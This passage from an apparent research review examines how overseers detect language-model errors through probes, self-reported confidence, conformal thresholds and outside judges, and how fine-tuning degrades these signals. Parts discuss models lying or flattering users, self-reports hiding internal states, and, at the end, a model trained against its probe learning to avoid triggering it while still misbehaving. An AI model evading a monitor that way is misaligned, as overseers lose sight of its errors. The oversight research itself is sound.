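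Srey and colleagues also tested single factual claims taken from longer passages. A probe trained on 256 graded claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set, but averaged 0.62 on eight other sets, including claims about cities, films and inventions. Entropy alone, with no training, scored 0.67 on the biographies and 0.68 on the others. The grading may explain part of the probe's drop, because the grader had reference evidence for the first set of biographies but not for the other sets.

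Self-report has a similar problem when part of it is trained on data. A model can state its confidence as a percentage for any question, but a calibrator that corrects those percentages is trained on particular questions, and Xi and colleagues found that theirs transferred poorly. The P(IK) value head that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia also did much worse on school mathematics.

### Backing off to sequence probability

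Probes do best on familiar questions and sequence probability holds up better on unfamiliar short-answer ones, so an overseer could switch between them. Stacey and colleagues propose a rule for switching called hybrid back-off. It uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a new answer's hidden states lie from those in the probe's training data. This distance is measured from the training average and adjusted for how much the training data vary in each direction.

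The rule then ranks this distance among the distances of the training examples. Let R be the rank as a fraction, so that R is 0.2 if the new case is farther out than about 20% of them. The weight on sequence probability is

weight = R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise

The probe gets the remaining weight. At R = 0.2, the combined score is 70% sequence probability and 30% probe. Once a case is farther out than half the training examples, the probe gets no weight. The rule converts both signals to ranks within the batch of test answers because their raw values are on different scales, so the published version can't score a single answer as it arrives.

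On short answers from Llama, hybrid back-off had a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data, better than either signal alone. With training data from nine other datasets, it had 0.61, again better than both. In the three harder settings it had 0.57, the same as sequence probability. On Gemma, with training data from nine other datasets, it had 0.61, slightly worse than the 0.64 for sequence probability alone. Hybrid back-off protects the overseer from a failing probe, but on very unfamiliar questions it adds nothing to the fallback signal.

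Hybrid back-off also depends on having a good fallback. Sequence probability was useless for long answers in these tests, perhaps because there are many acceptable ways to phrase a long answer. On familiar long-answer data, hybrid back-off reduced Llama's PRR from 0.32 with the probe alone to 0.20. An overseer whose provider doesn't return token probabilities can't use this fallback.

### Reweighting the calibration set

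Even with better ranking, the overseer still wouldn't know where to set the threshold for a new domain. An overseer with a batch of the new questions but no graded answers to them can give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble them. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2019, called weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration score by how common that kind of question is in the new domain divided by how common it is in the calibration set.

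Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, explain why this is difficult for text. Prompts vary in too many ways for anyone to estimate the ratio directly. The original method also assigns the new question's own weight to an infinite score, as a precaution. If the new question resembles almost nothing in the calibration set, that weight swamps the others and the layer has to return every possible answer. Their version works as follows:

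1. A separate program converts each calibration prompt and each new prompt into a vector, in their main tests one of 384 numbers.
2. A classifier learns to tell the new prompts from the calibration prompts. If it gives a calibration prompt a probability p of being new, and there are equal numbers of each, the prompt's weight is p/(1 − p).
3. The infinite score gets the same weight as the most heavily weighted calibration prompt, instead of the new question's own weight.
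4. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total, where α is the target error rate.

Suppose the calibration set has 20 geography questions and 9 chemistry questions, and the new batch is mostly chemistry. The classifier gives each geography question a p of 0.2, for a weight of 0.25, and each chemistry question a p of 0.75, for a weight of 3. The total weight is 35, with 5 from the geography questions, 27 from the chemistry questions and 3 from the infinite score. With a 10% target, the threshold must cover 90% of that, or 31.5. If the highest scores belong to chemistry questions, leaving out the top one would reduce the covered weight to 29, so the threshold rises to the highest score. Standard conformal prediction would have used the third highest.

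With a 5% target, the threshold would need to cover a total weight of 33.25. The calibration questions' weights add up to only 32, so the layer would have to return every answer. This happens because the overseer has little evidence about chemistry. The 29 calibration questions are equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights).

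The method therefore requires that the calibration set contain at least some questions like the new ones, and that questions with similar vectors have similar scores. The second condition could fail if the vectors capture a question's topic but not its difficulty, since an easy and a hard chemistry question might then have similar vectors. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a penalty, which grows as the scores of the heavily weighted questions differ more from those of the new ones. The overseer can't calculate the penalty without graded answers from the new domain, so in practice they have no specific coverage figure to rely on.

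Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on all 272 ways of calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, with a coverage target of 90%. Under standard conformal prediction, every model fell well below the target for some pairs of subjects, and several fell at least slightly below it for more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model and helped most where coverage had been worst. It also made the prediction sets modestly larger, which may account for some of the improvement, because they didn't compare reweighting with standard conformal prediction at a stricter target. Their scores came from the models' output probabilities, so the test doesn't show how reweighting works with an internal score.

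A change in the mix of familiar questions is easier to handle. Suppose a threshold gives 98% coverage on trivia and 82% on mathematics. Coverage is 90% on an even mix, but 83.6% if nine questions in ten are mathematics. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to estimate the new mix, then choose the threshold that gives the target coverage for it. They prove the guarantee holds if the classifier's estimates of the mix are right on average.

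Their language test used a version that needs no domain labels and instead gives more weight to calibration questions similar to the new one. When Llama-3-8B answered varying mixes of trivia and school mathematics questions, this version kept the share of wrong answers flagged closer to the target than the standard method did. The proof doesn't cover this version, and neither version is meant for a domain that is missing from the calibration set.

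### Whether the combined view survives

Combining the two helps on familiar questions. The conformal layer provides the guarantee, and an internal score that ranks answers better lets the layer meet it while rejecting fewer correct answers. On new kinds of question, the two parts don't make up for each other's weaknesses. A conformal layer can't fix a probe whose weights point in the wrong direction, and a more robust score doesn't restore the exchangeability that the guarantee requires. Reweighting changes the threshold but not the ranking of answers. Hybrid back-off can improve the ranking, but it offers no guarantee.

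The layer-wise results and the ProbeDrift results are compatible. The layer-wise score and sequence probability come straight from the model's computations, without learning from graded answers, so they have no weights fitted to the old questions, whereas a probe on the full hidden state has thousands. This may explain why an internal score helped in one study while probes failed in the other. A direct test would compare a probe, the layer-wise score and sequence probability inside the same conformal layer under the same change of subject, but none of these studies did this.

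The more dependable remedy is to grade some answers to the new kind of question. Srey and colleagues found that probes became useful with about 128 to 256 graded examples and improved only modestly with more. To calibrate the conformal layer, the overseer would need to grade a separate batch. If later questions resemble that batch, they are exchangeable with it and the guarantee applies again.

Until the overseer has those grades, sequence probability is the safest of these signals for short answers, and any coverage figure from the old calibration set should be treated as a guess. The classifier used for reweighting needs no graded answers, so it can also serve as a warning. If it easily separates the new questions from the old ones, or if the effective sample size is very small, the overseer should start grading before accepting answers automatically.

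## Whether a model knows more about its errors than an outsider can infer

Probes and self-reports both rely on the model that gave the answer. But a second model that reads the same question and answer might predict the errors just as well. If so, an overseer could use a good outside judge instead of the first model's hidden states and stated confidence, and this would also work for rented models. The argument for examining a model's internals is strongest if the model has privileged knowledge, meaning information in its internals about its own correctness that an outside observer cannot infer.

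To test whether a model knows more about its errors than an outsider can infer, researchers give an outsider the same graded answers to learn from, then check whether the model still predicts its own errors better. A good score from a probe or a self-report isn't enough without this comparison. A probe with an AUROC of 0.85, for example, may only be detecting how obscure the question is, which another model could also estimate.

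### Two large models predict each other's errors

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open models of similar size. Both answered questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and a judge model with the answer key graded their responses. The researchers then trained each model to predict its own errors and, separately, the other's. The predictor saw the question, the response and the name of the model that gave it. The predictor's score was a version of P(True). Training used about 10,000 graded responses and testing about 3,500. The table shows the AUROCs for this test and for a second version in which the predictor saw only the question.

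| Whose errors | Predictor | With the response | Without the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 0.747 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.875 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.784 | 0.732 |

When the models could see the response, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. Qwen answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen could more often recognize a wrong answer because it knew the right one. This advantage could hide any self-knowledge that Llama had.

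Withholding the response removes most of that advantage, because the predictor has no answer to check and must judge how likely the named model is to get the question right. The two models then predicted Llama's errors about equally well, with Qwen ahead by 0.006. Qwen's lead was larger on its own errors, at 0.031. The difference between these leads could be a trace of self-knowledge, but it is small enough that it could also be chance. The researchers found no consistent advantage for self-prediction in tests of other models, from 3 billion parameters up.

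They also compared five smaller models without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, but it judged its own answers least well, with an AUROC of 0.794 compared with 0.819 to 0.844 for the other four models' answers. Kadavath and colleagues had also found that models judged smaller models' answers better than their own. One likely reason is that a model is less likely to make a mistake it can recognize.

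### An outsider trained on many models' records

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the graded responses of eight models together. Qwen has about a ninth of Llama3-70B's parameters, but it predicted which of Llama's responses were correct with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). Most of that gap comes from the training, because Llama had not been trained to judge its answers. After training on its own graded responses, Llama reached 0.788, still 0.061 below Qwen, which had trained on about eight times as many graded responses.

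The outsider's advantage was much smaller when the model's self-report was already good. On responses from Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight models, the outsider had an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's own untrained P(True).

Most of what the outsider learned seems to apply to any model. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the answering model lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. After training on MMLU alone, the outsider also ranked TriviaQA answers about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896. Its calibration did not transfer as well, but recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA data cut its expected calibration error from 0.105 to 0.031.

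### Questions on which the models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests like these can miss privileged knowledge because models tend to get the same questions right. It studied three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems.

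Suppose a probe on Llama's hidden states perfectly predicts whether Llama will be right, but detects nothing about Gemma. If the two models agree on 80 of 100 questions, the probe's predictions will also be correct for Gemma on those 80. The probe would seem to be a good outside predictor of Gemma's errors, although all its information is about Llama.

Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read the model's own hidden states and others read those of another model given the same question, in both cases from the end of the question, before any answer. Across all the questions, using a model's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage. On factual questions, Gemma's hidden states predicted its own errors somewhat better than other models' hidden states did. But Gemma's were also usually the best outside source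 for predicting the other models' errors, so they may simply represent questions better.

The researchers then looked only at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions, the model's own hidden states now beat the best outside ones in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside AUROC and a perfect 1, which would raise an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.525. The researchers found no advantage in mathematics.

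They trained the probes on all the questions and used the disagreements only for testing. On the disagreements, Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong. If they had trained on those questions alone, the outside probe could have learned to detect Llama's success and predict the opposite for Gemma. It would again have seemed to predict Gemma's success well without any information about Gemma.

But their choice puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. In the example, the probe that detects Llama's success is right about Gemma on the 80 agreements and wrong on all 20 disagreements. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from a clue that misleads the outside probe on these questions, rather than from extra information in the model's own hidden states. The result is still evidence that hidden states hold some information specific to each model, because otherwise both probes should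 do equally badly, but it probably overstates how useful that information is.

A model's own hidden states have only a small advantage over an outsider's. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model as another possible outsider, the gains for the three original models on factual questions ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, and two of the nine gains were no longer statistically significant. On TriviaQA, the AUROC works out to about 0.53 for Gemma's own hidden states and 0.50 for the best outsider's, so neither was much use. The best single layer gave larger gains, up to 0.081.

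An overseer can't pick out these questions in advance either, because that requires knowing which model is right. With a second model, the overseer can see when the two answers differ, but that is already an outside signal. The result on all the questions is the better guide for ordinary use, and on that full set the two kinds of probe were about equally good.

Factual questions and mathematics may differ because whether a model remembers a fact depends on its own training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is largely visible in the problem. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew through the later ones, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts. But these probes ran before the model had started its solution, so they couldn't detect any private information the model might have about mistakes it makes while working.

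### Access by probe and access by self-report

A probe may be able to read information in the hidden states that doesn't affect what the model reports. This could help explain why the two studies differ. Ashuach and colleagues read hidden states directly, while Xiao and colleagues trained the model to judge its own response in a new prompt. Xiao and colleagues also didn't test disagreements separately, so they could have missed a small private advantage.

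A probe that outperforms a model's self-report isn't by itself evidence that the model has privileged knowledge. The probe in Cacioli's experiment ranked answers far better than the model's stated confidence did, but an outside model might have matched the probe.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily researchers can mistake a model's inferences from its input for introspection. Earlier studies had sorted examples into classes using a model's hidden states, then found that the model could predict the classes of new examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers using only representations of the input words, taken before the model had processed them in context. These classifiers did as well as the model or better. In one test with three classes, Gemma 3 27B had been right 48% of the time, and a classifier was right 57% of the time. The model's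 success therefore didn't require access to its own hidden states.

A test can rule out this explanation by changing the hidden states directly, which leaves no trace in the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did this by adding a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the hidden states and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At one injection strength, Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8% of the injections and gave no false alarms. The researchers then removed the direction in its hidden states associated with refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials without an injection. They suggest that training had taught the model to deny having internal states. If so, a model's self-reports can leave out information that the model could otherwise report.

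It's less clear what the model detects. Singh and colleagues tried a similar experiment on four open models, but in some trials they injected nothing and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept instead. The models often reported an injection anyway, so they may be noticing that something is unusual without being able to tell where it came from. Neither experiment involved judging whether an answer was right.

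### Do models predict their own behaviour better?

If models had privileged access to how they will behave, they might also have privileged access to their errors. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour.

Some later results agree. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models, without extra training, to predict features of their own behavior, such as a particular word in their next response or their choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested models' explanations of their judgments. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and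 explain why, and other models would then use the explanation to predict its judgment of a similar patient. The model's own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the prediction errors, compared with 28% to 33% for explanations by a model from another family that had given the same judgment. The advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five model families. Some of it may come from reasoning that only the model could see, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage.

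Other tests found no such advantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour or the other's, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that a Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that a different model could infer the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from a text as accurately as the model that wrote it.

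Similarity between models may explain some of the positive results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study which found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and have no further advantage when predicting themselves. An overseer might then get much of the benefit of self-prediction by using a similar model.

The largest reported advantage comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), in which Qwen3.6-27B was trained to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role called the observer. In tests that included lying and changing an answer to please the user, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, while GLM-5.3, an outside model without that training, scored 0.828. In a test of false claims, such as having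 run code, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 from the transcript alone, but both trained outsiders scored below 0.63. They must have been poor judges for some reason other than lack of access, so the observer's lead over GLM-5.3 is a better guide to what access adds. That comparison is still unequal, since GLM-5.3 hadn't learned from Qwen's record. The tests also concerned misconduct and hidden influences on answers, not factual mistakes.

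### How far the results extend to frontier models

The main tests of correctness used models of at most 72 billion parameters, and Ashuach and colleagues tested none larger than 32 billion. Their 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern as the smaller ones on two of the three factual datasets, which is some evidence that the result isn't limited to very small models.

Results for models nearer the frontier are mixed and mostly concern behaviour. The models Mayne and colleagues tested included GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues give an example of frontier models failing to predict their own behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a misleading statement to an arithmetic problem would not change their answer, but it changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for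 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* comes closer to testing models' knowledge of their errors. Leading models from 2025 and earlier chose whether to answer each question or pass it to a teammate. Larger and newer models were generally better at keeping the questions they could answer, but the correlation between keeping a question and getting it right never exceeded 0.32. Some of that correlation may reflect visible cues such as the question's length. The experiment didn't check whether an outside model could have chosen equally well.

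For the strongest models, the overseer also has no stronger model to use as the outsider. When Xiao and colleagues hid the responses, Qwen2.5-7B predicted the errors of the stronger Qwen3-8B less well than Qwen3-8B did, with an AUROC of 0.714 against 0.756. But Qwen3-8B was also better than Qwen2.5-7B at predicting Qwen2.5-7B's errors. A frontier model might therefore be the best available judge of its own answers just because it is the most capable model, without having any privileged knowledge. Graded records can make up for some of an outsider's weakness, as they did when an 8-billion-parameter model judged Llama3-70B on exam questions. But the small model could answer many of those questions itself, and a weaker outsider may do much worse on questions that only the frontier model can answer.

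## What fine-tuning does to each signal

Developers keep training models after overseers have begun to rely on them. A provider may release an updated version, or a firm may fine-tune an open model on its own documents. Even if the overseer's questions stay the same, a signal fitted to the old model may not work on the new one.

The two kinds of further training that matter most here are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

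### Conformal thresholds go stale

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned five models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters on one task after another. They set a conformal threshold for each task, aiming for 90% coverage, and left it unchanged as training continued. Across seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. The ratio of the two losses averaged 3.4. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B on a series of language-understanding tasks, coverage fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

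Coverage can fall this way because accuracy depends only on the model's top answer, while coverage also depends on the probabilities of the others. In the earlier example, the layer returned every option with a probability of at least 0.17, so with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contained the first two options. Suppose the second is correct, and fine-tuning changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. The model's top answer is still wrong, so accuracy hasn't changed, but the set now contains only that wrong answer.

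If fine-tuning sharpens the probabilities everywhere, most prediction sets shrink to the top answer and coverage falls towards accuracy. This may have happened to Pythia-1.4B on MNLI, where one round of training on an unrelated task cut coverage from 0.87 to 0.34 while accuracy changed by two points. But accuracy was already only 0.30, no better than guessing among MNLI's three labels, so there was little accuracy to lose.

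The size of the average loss is also uncertain, because the published figures don't fully agree. In that same run, coverage averaged 0.93 across the six tasks after the last round of training, but the average loss across three runs of the same model on the same tasks was 15 points.

An overseer who tracks only accuracy could easily miss the drop in coverage. On a mixed sequence of tasks, Llama-3 8B lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage. Shihab and colleagues tried ten standard methods for stopping a model from forgetting earlier tasks. The most effective, which mixes 5% of the earlier training examples into the new ones, cut the accuracy loss to 1.7 points but the coverage loss only to 22.8.

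In Pythia-1.4B, changes in accuracy explained 18% of the variation in coverage, and the size of the shift in nonconformity scores explained 89%. The second result nearly follows from the definition of coverage, which at a fixed threshold is the share of correct answers that score at or below it. It confirms that the scores moved but doesn't explain why. The researchers suggest that larger models have sharper probabilities and so lose more coverage. Llama-3 8B did lose the most on average, but the smallest model lost more than the two models of about a billion parameters.

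### Refitting the threshold

The researchers call the repair calibration replay. The overseer collects a set of graded cases for each task, keeps them out of training, and rescores them after every update to compute a new threshold. In the example above, the new threshold might admit any option with a probability of at least 0.08, which would bring the correct answer back into the set. The table shows how much coverage Llama-3 8B lost on the mixed sequence with this and other repairs.

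| Repair after each update | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| One threshold, from the latest task's cases | 12.8 |
| A new temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, from all tasks' cases together | 5.6 |
| A threshold for each task, from 200 cases each | 1.8 |
| A threshold for each task, from 1,000 fresh cases each | 1.1 |

Pooling all the tasks does worse than setting separate thresholds because it guarantees only average coverage. The remaining 1.8 points may be mostly chance, since coverage from a set of 200 cases is typically about two points above or below 90%. With 50 cases per task, the loss was 4.8 points.

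This takes little work when the questions have fixed answers, because the overseer can reuse the old answer key and only has to run the new model. Free-text questions take more work, because someone has to grade the new model's answers.

Refitting restores coverage but not accuracy. The model's accuracy on the earlier questions was still about eight points lower than before. Shihab and colleagues don't report the size of the sets, which may have grown. If so, an overseer who accepts an answer only when it is alone in its set might accept far fewer answers.

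### When the ranking changes

A new threshold can't help if fine-tuning changes the order in which a score ranks the answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tested for this with 12 scores, built from token probabilities or from agreement between samples, on six models and three tasks: translation into Afrikaans, reading comprehension and school mathematics. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and improved in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the combinations that got worse and 47 of those that improved.

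Most of the significant change seems to come early in training. Between the first pass through the training data and the end of training, PRR got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of those changes were significant. The researchers note that some models weren't really attempting the task before fine-tuning, so their initial scores may have meant little. Later passes could still matter in individual cases. PRR fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next, and the best score for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model changed during training.

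The near-even split between better and worse may be partly an artefact of how the study oriented its scores. For one small model's translations, it reports 0.209 for average token probability and −0.208 for average token entropy. Entropy is high when a model is unsure, so an overseer would reverse it before using it as confidence, and the two scores should then move together. Similar pairs with opposite signs appear in much of the results. If the researchers didn't reverse the uncertainty scores, many of the changes they counted as worse were improvements, and vice versa. The results would still show that fine-tuning can change a ranking a lot, but not how often it makes the ranking worse.

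The study also found that probability-based scores tended to become overconfident after fine-tuning, while agreement-based scores tended to become underconfident. One reason is that the scores depend on more than the output's quality. For example, an output that resembles the training data can get a high probability even if it is wrong. Before fine-tuning, one model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a score of 0.39. Afterwards, it answered that lightning never strikes the same place twice, with a score of 0.70.

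### Probes on updated models

A probe's weights fit one model's hidden states, and fine-tuning changes those states, but probes often still work afterward. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. These were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by training the base model on a stronger model's written reasoning.

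In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, which is modest because unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart. If nothing else had changed, a probe would keep a fraction of the separation between the two groups equal to the cosine of the angle, or 87% at 30 degrees. The AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the kind of prompt used for training and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

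The probes were partly detecting alarming language. On the independent set, they flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. A probe that relies on the words of the request should transfer easily, because fine-tuning doesn't change those words.

How well a probe works after fine-tuning also depends on which token's hidden state it reads. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) applied unchanged harmfulness probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The training data were innocuous, such as general instructions and medical exam questions, but in 84 versions the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template,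 the standard text that follows the request and prompts the model to reply.

Probes at the end of the request worked as well as before in all 138 versions, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. Probes at the end of the template changed along with the model's behaviour. In the versions that had become more compliant, the typical probe kept only 38% of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests, and at the old threshold it missed 39% of the harmful ones. Its AUROC was still at least 0.981, so, as with the conformal layers, fine-tuning largely preserved the ranking but made the old threshold unreliable.

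This matters for correctness probes because they often read the last token before the answer, which in a chat model is the end of the template. Cao and colleagues also tested a probe for whether a request was longer than usual, a property unrelated to harm. This probe lost separation at the end of the template in every version, so fine-tuning seems to disturb that position generally. An overseer could try probing the end of the question instead, though a probe there can't use anything the model works out later.

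### Do correctness probes survive too?

Fine-tuning doesn't change whether a request is harmful, so the old harmfulness labels stay valid, but it can change whether the model's own answer is right. If fine-tuning teaches the model facts it lacked, a probe could keep detecting exactly what it did before and still be wrong about which questions the model will miss.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found a difference of this kind when they moved probes between models from four families, using 600 ordinary sentences to align one model's hidden states with another's. Probes for properties of the prompt kept most of their performance. Probes for whether a model would abandon its answer to agree with the user did worse. The AUROC of one type fell from 0.82 to 0.62, and that of a simpler type fell from 0.78 to 0.71. About a third of the simpler type's drop was because the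 two models abandoned their answers on different prompts. A fine-tuned model is usually much closer to its original than these models were to each other, so the loss should be smaller.

Studies of truth and factual knowledge are more encouraging. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The direction that separated true statements from false ones was very similar in both versions, while the direction linked to refusing requests was not. But the researchers wrote simple statements, such as which country a city is in, whose truth doesn't depend on the model. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) is more relevant here because its labels were the models' own answers. For many attributes, probes trained on a base model could predict what the fine-tuned version would answer,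 though this is different from predicting whether the answer is right.

None of these studies trains a probe to predict whether a model's own answers are correct and then applies it unchanged to a fine-tuned version of that model. Until one does, an overseer should grade a batch of the new model's answers before trusting the old probe. If the probe fails, the same graded answers can help train a replacement. Srey and colleagues found 128 to 256 graded examples useful, and that many may be enough.

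Another option is to keep the probe on a fixed model that reads the new model's answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe on Mistral-Small-24B that looked for made-up details performed almost as well when trained on text from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own text, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. The overseer has to run a second model and loses access to any private information in the new model, but there was little such information in the results covered in the previous section.

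Fine-tuning the model that reads the text can even improve error detection. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used a probe on Gemma-2-9B, a separate model from the one that wrote the text, to detect passages that contradict their source. Fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 correct passages of the relevant kind raised the probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, from 0.75 to 0.89.

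### Self-reports after further training

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affect a model's probabilities differently. Suppose a model can't tell 100 similar questions apart, and the right answer is "yes" for 70 of them. Supervised fine-tuning penalizes the model least when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.70. Reinforcement learning that gives one point per right answer favours a probability near 1, because always saying "yes" earns 70 points, while saying it 70% of the time earns 58 on average.

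Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained separate copies on the same material with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. On three open-ended tasks, they measured self-report with a version of P(True). On four tasks with fixed options, they used the probability of the chosen option. The table averages their results for each group of tasks.

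| Training | Self-report AUROC | Self-report ECE | Option-probability AUROC | Option-probability ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.822 | 0.161 | 0.795 | 0.165 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.910 | 0.049 | 0.857 | 0.022 |
| GRPO | 0.851 | 0.131 | 0.778 | 0.139 |
| DPO | 0.777 | 0.114 | 0.791 | 0.120 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best. But the training material included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so the training was partly direct practice at self-report. Ordinary fine-tuning on a firm's documents may not have the same benefit.

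Xie and colleagues' results are milder than their claim that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Calibration error fell under both methods, a drop they attribute to the models getting more answers right. GRPO also slightly improved the ranking of the self-reports. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show what that first round did.

Better calibration made the self-reports easier to use. In one test, the system looked up information whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so the overseer could choose almost any lookup rate.

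Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found more harm from reinforcement learning. As they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, its average confidence on a competition exam rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By then the model was about equally confident in nearly every answer, so the overseer had little basis for ranking answers by confidence.

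They argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration conflict. In an overconfident model, making right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, which is already too high. In their proof, they hold accuracy fixed when they work out the effect on calibration, although higher accuracy by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. That may be why ECE fell in one study while overconfidence grew in the other.

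To fix this, they have the model state its confidence after its answer, and they reward the two separately. They reward the answer for being right, and the confidence for matching both the outcome of that answer and the share of sampled answers that were right. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this cut ECE from 0.435 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, and accuracy was about as high as under plain GRPO. Two earlier methods that combined the goals in a single objective reached lower accuracy.

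Rewarding a model for pleasing the user might damage its calibration more than rewarding it for being right, but *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) is weak evidence either way. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for sounding certain. Despite the title, ECE on 1,000 exam questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). A control model trained on correct trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099. The experiment measured the probability of the chosen option, not what the model would have said about its confidence. The model also tended to correct the planted errors before training, and 750 training steps may not have changed it much.

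A calibrator could repair whatever damage there was. Sahoo fitted one on 200 of the questions, and the sycophantic model's ECE on the other 800 fell from 0.107 to 0.042, lower than the original model's 0.060 after recalibration.

### Training a model against its own probe

In the studies of probes so far, fine-tuning had some other goal and changed the signal by accident. A developer can also train directly on the signal, for instance by penalizing a model whenever a probe detects something wrong. The model may then learn to avoid triggering the probe without changing its behaviour, so the overseer would see no warning even though the problem remained.

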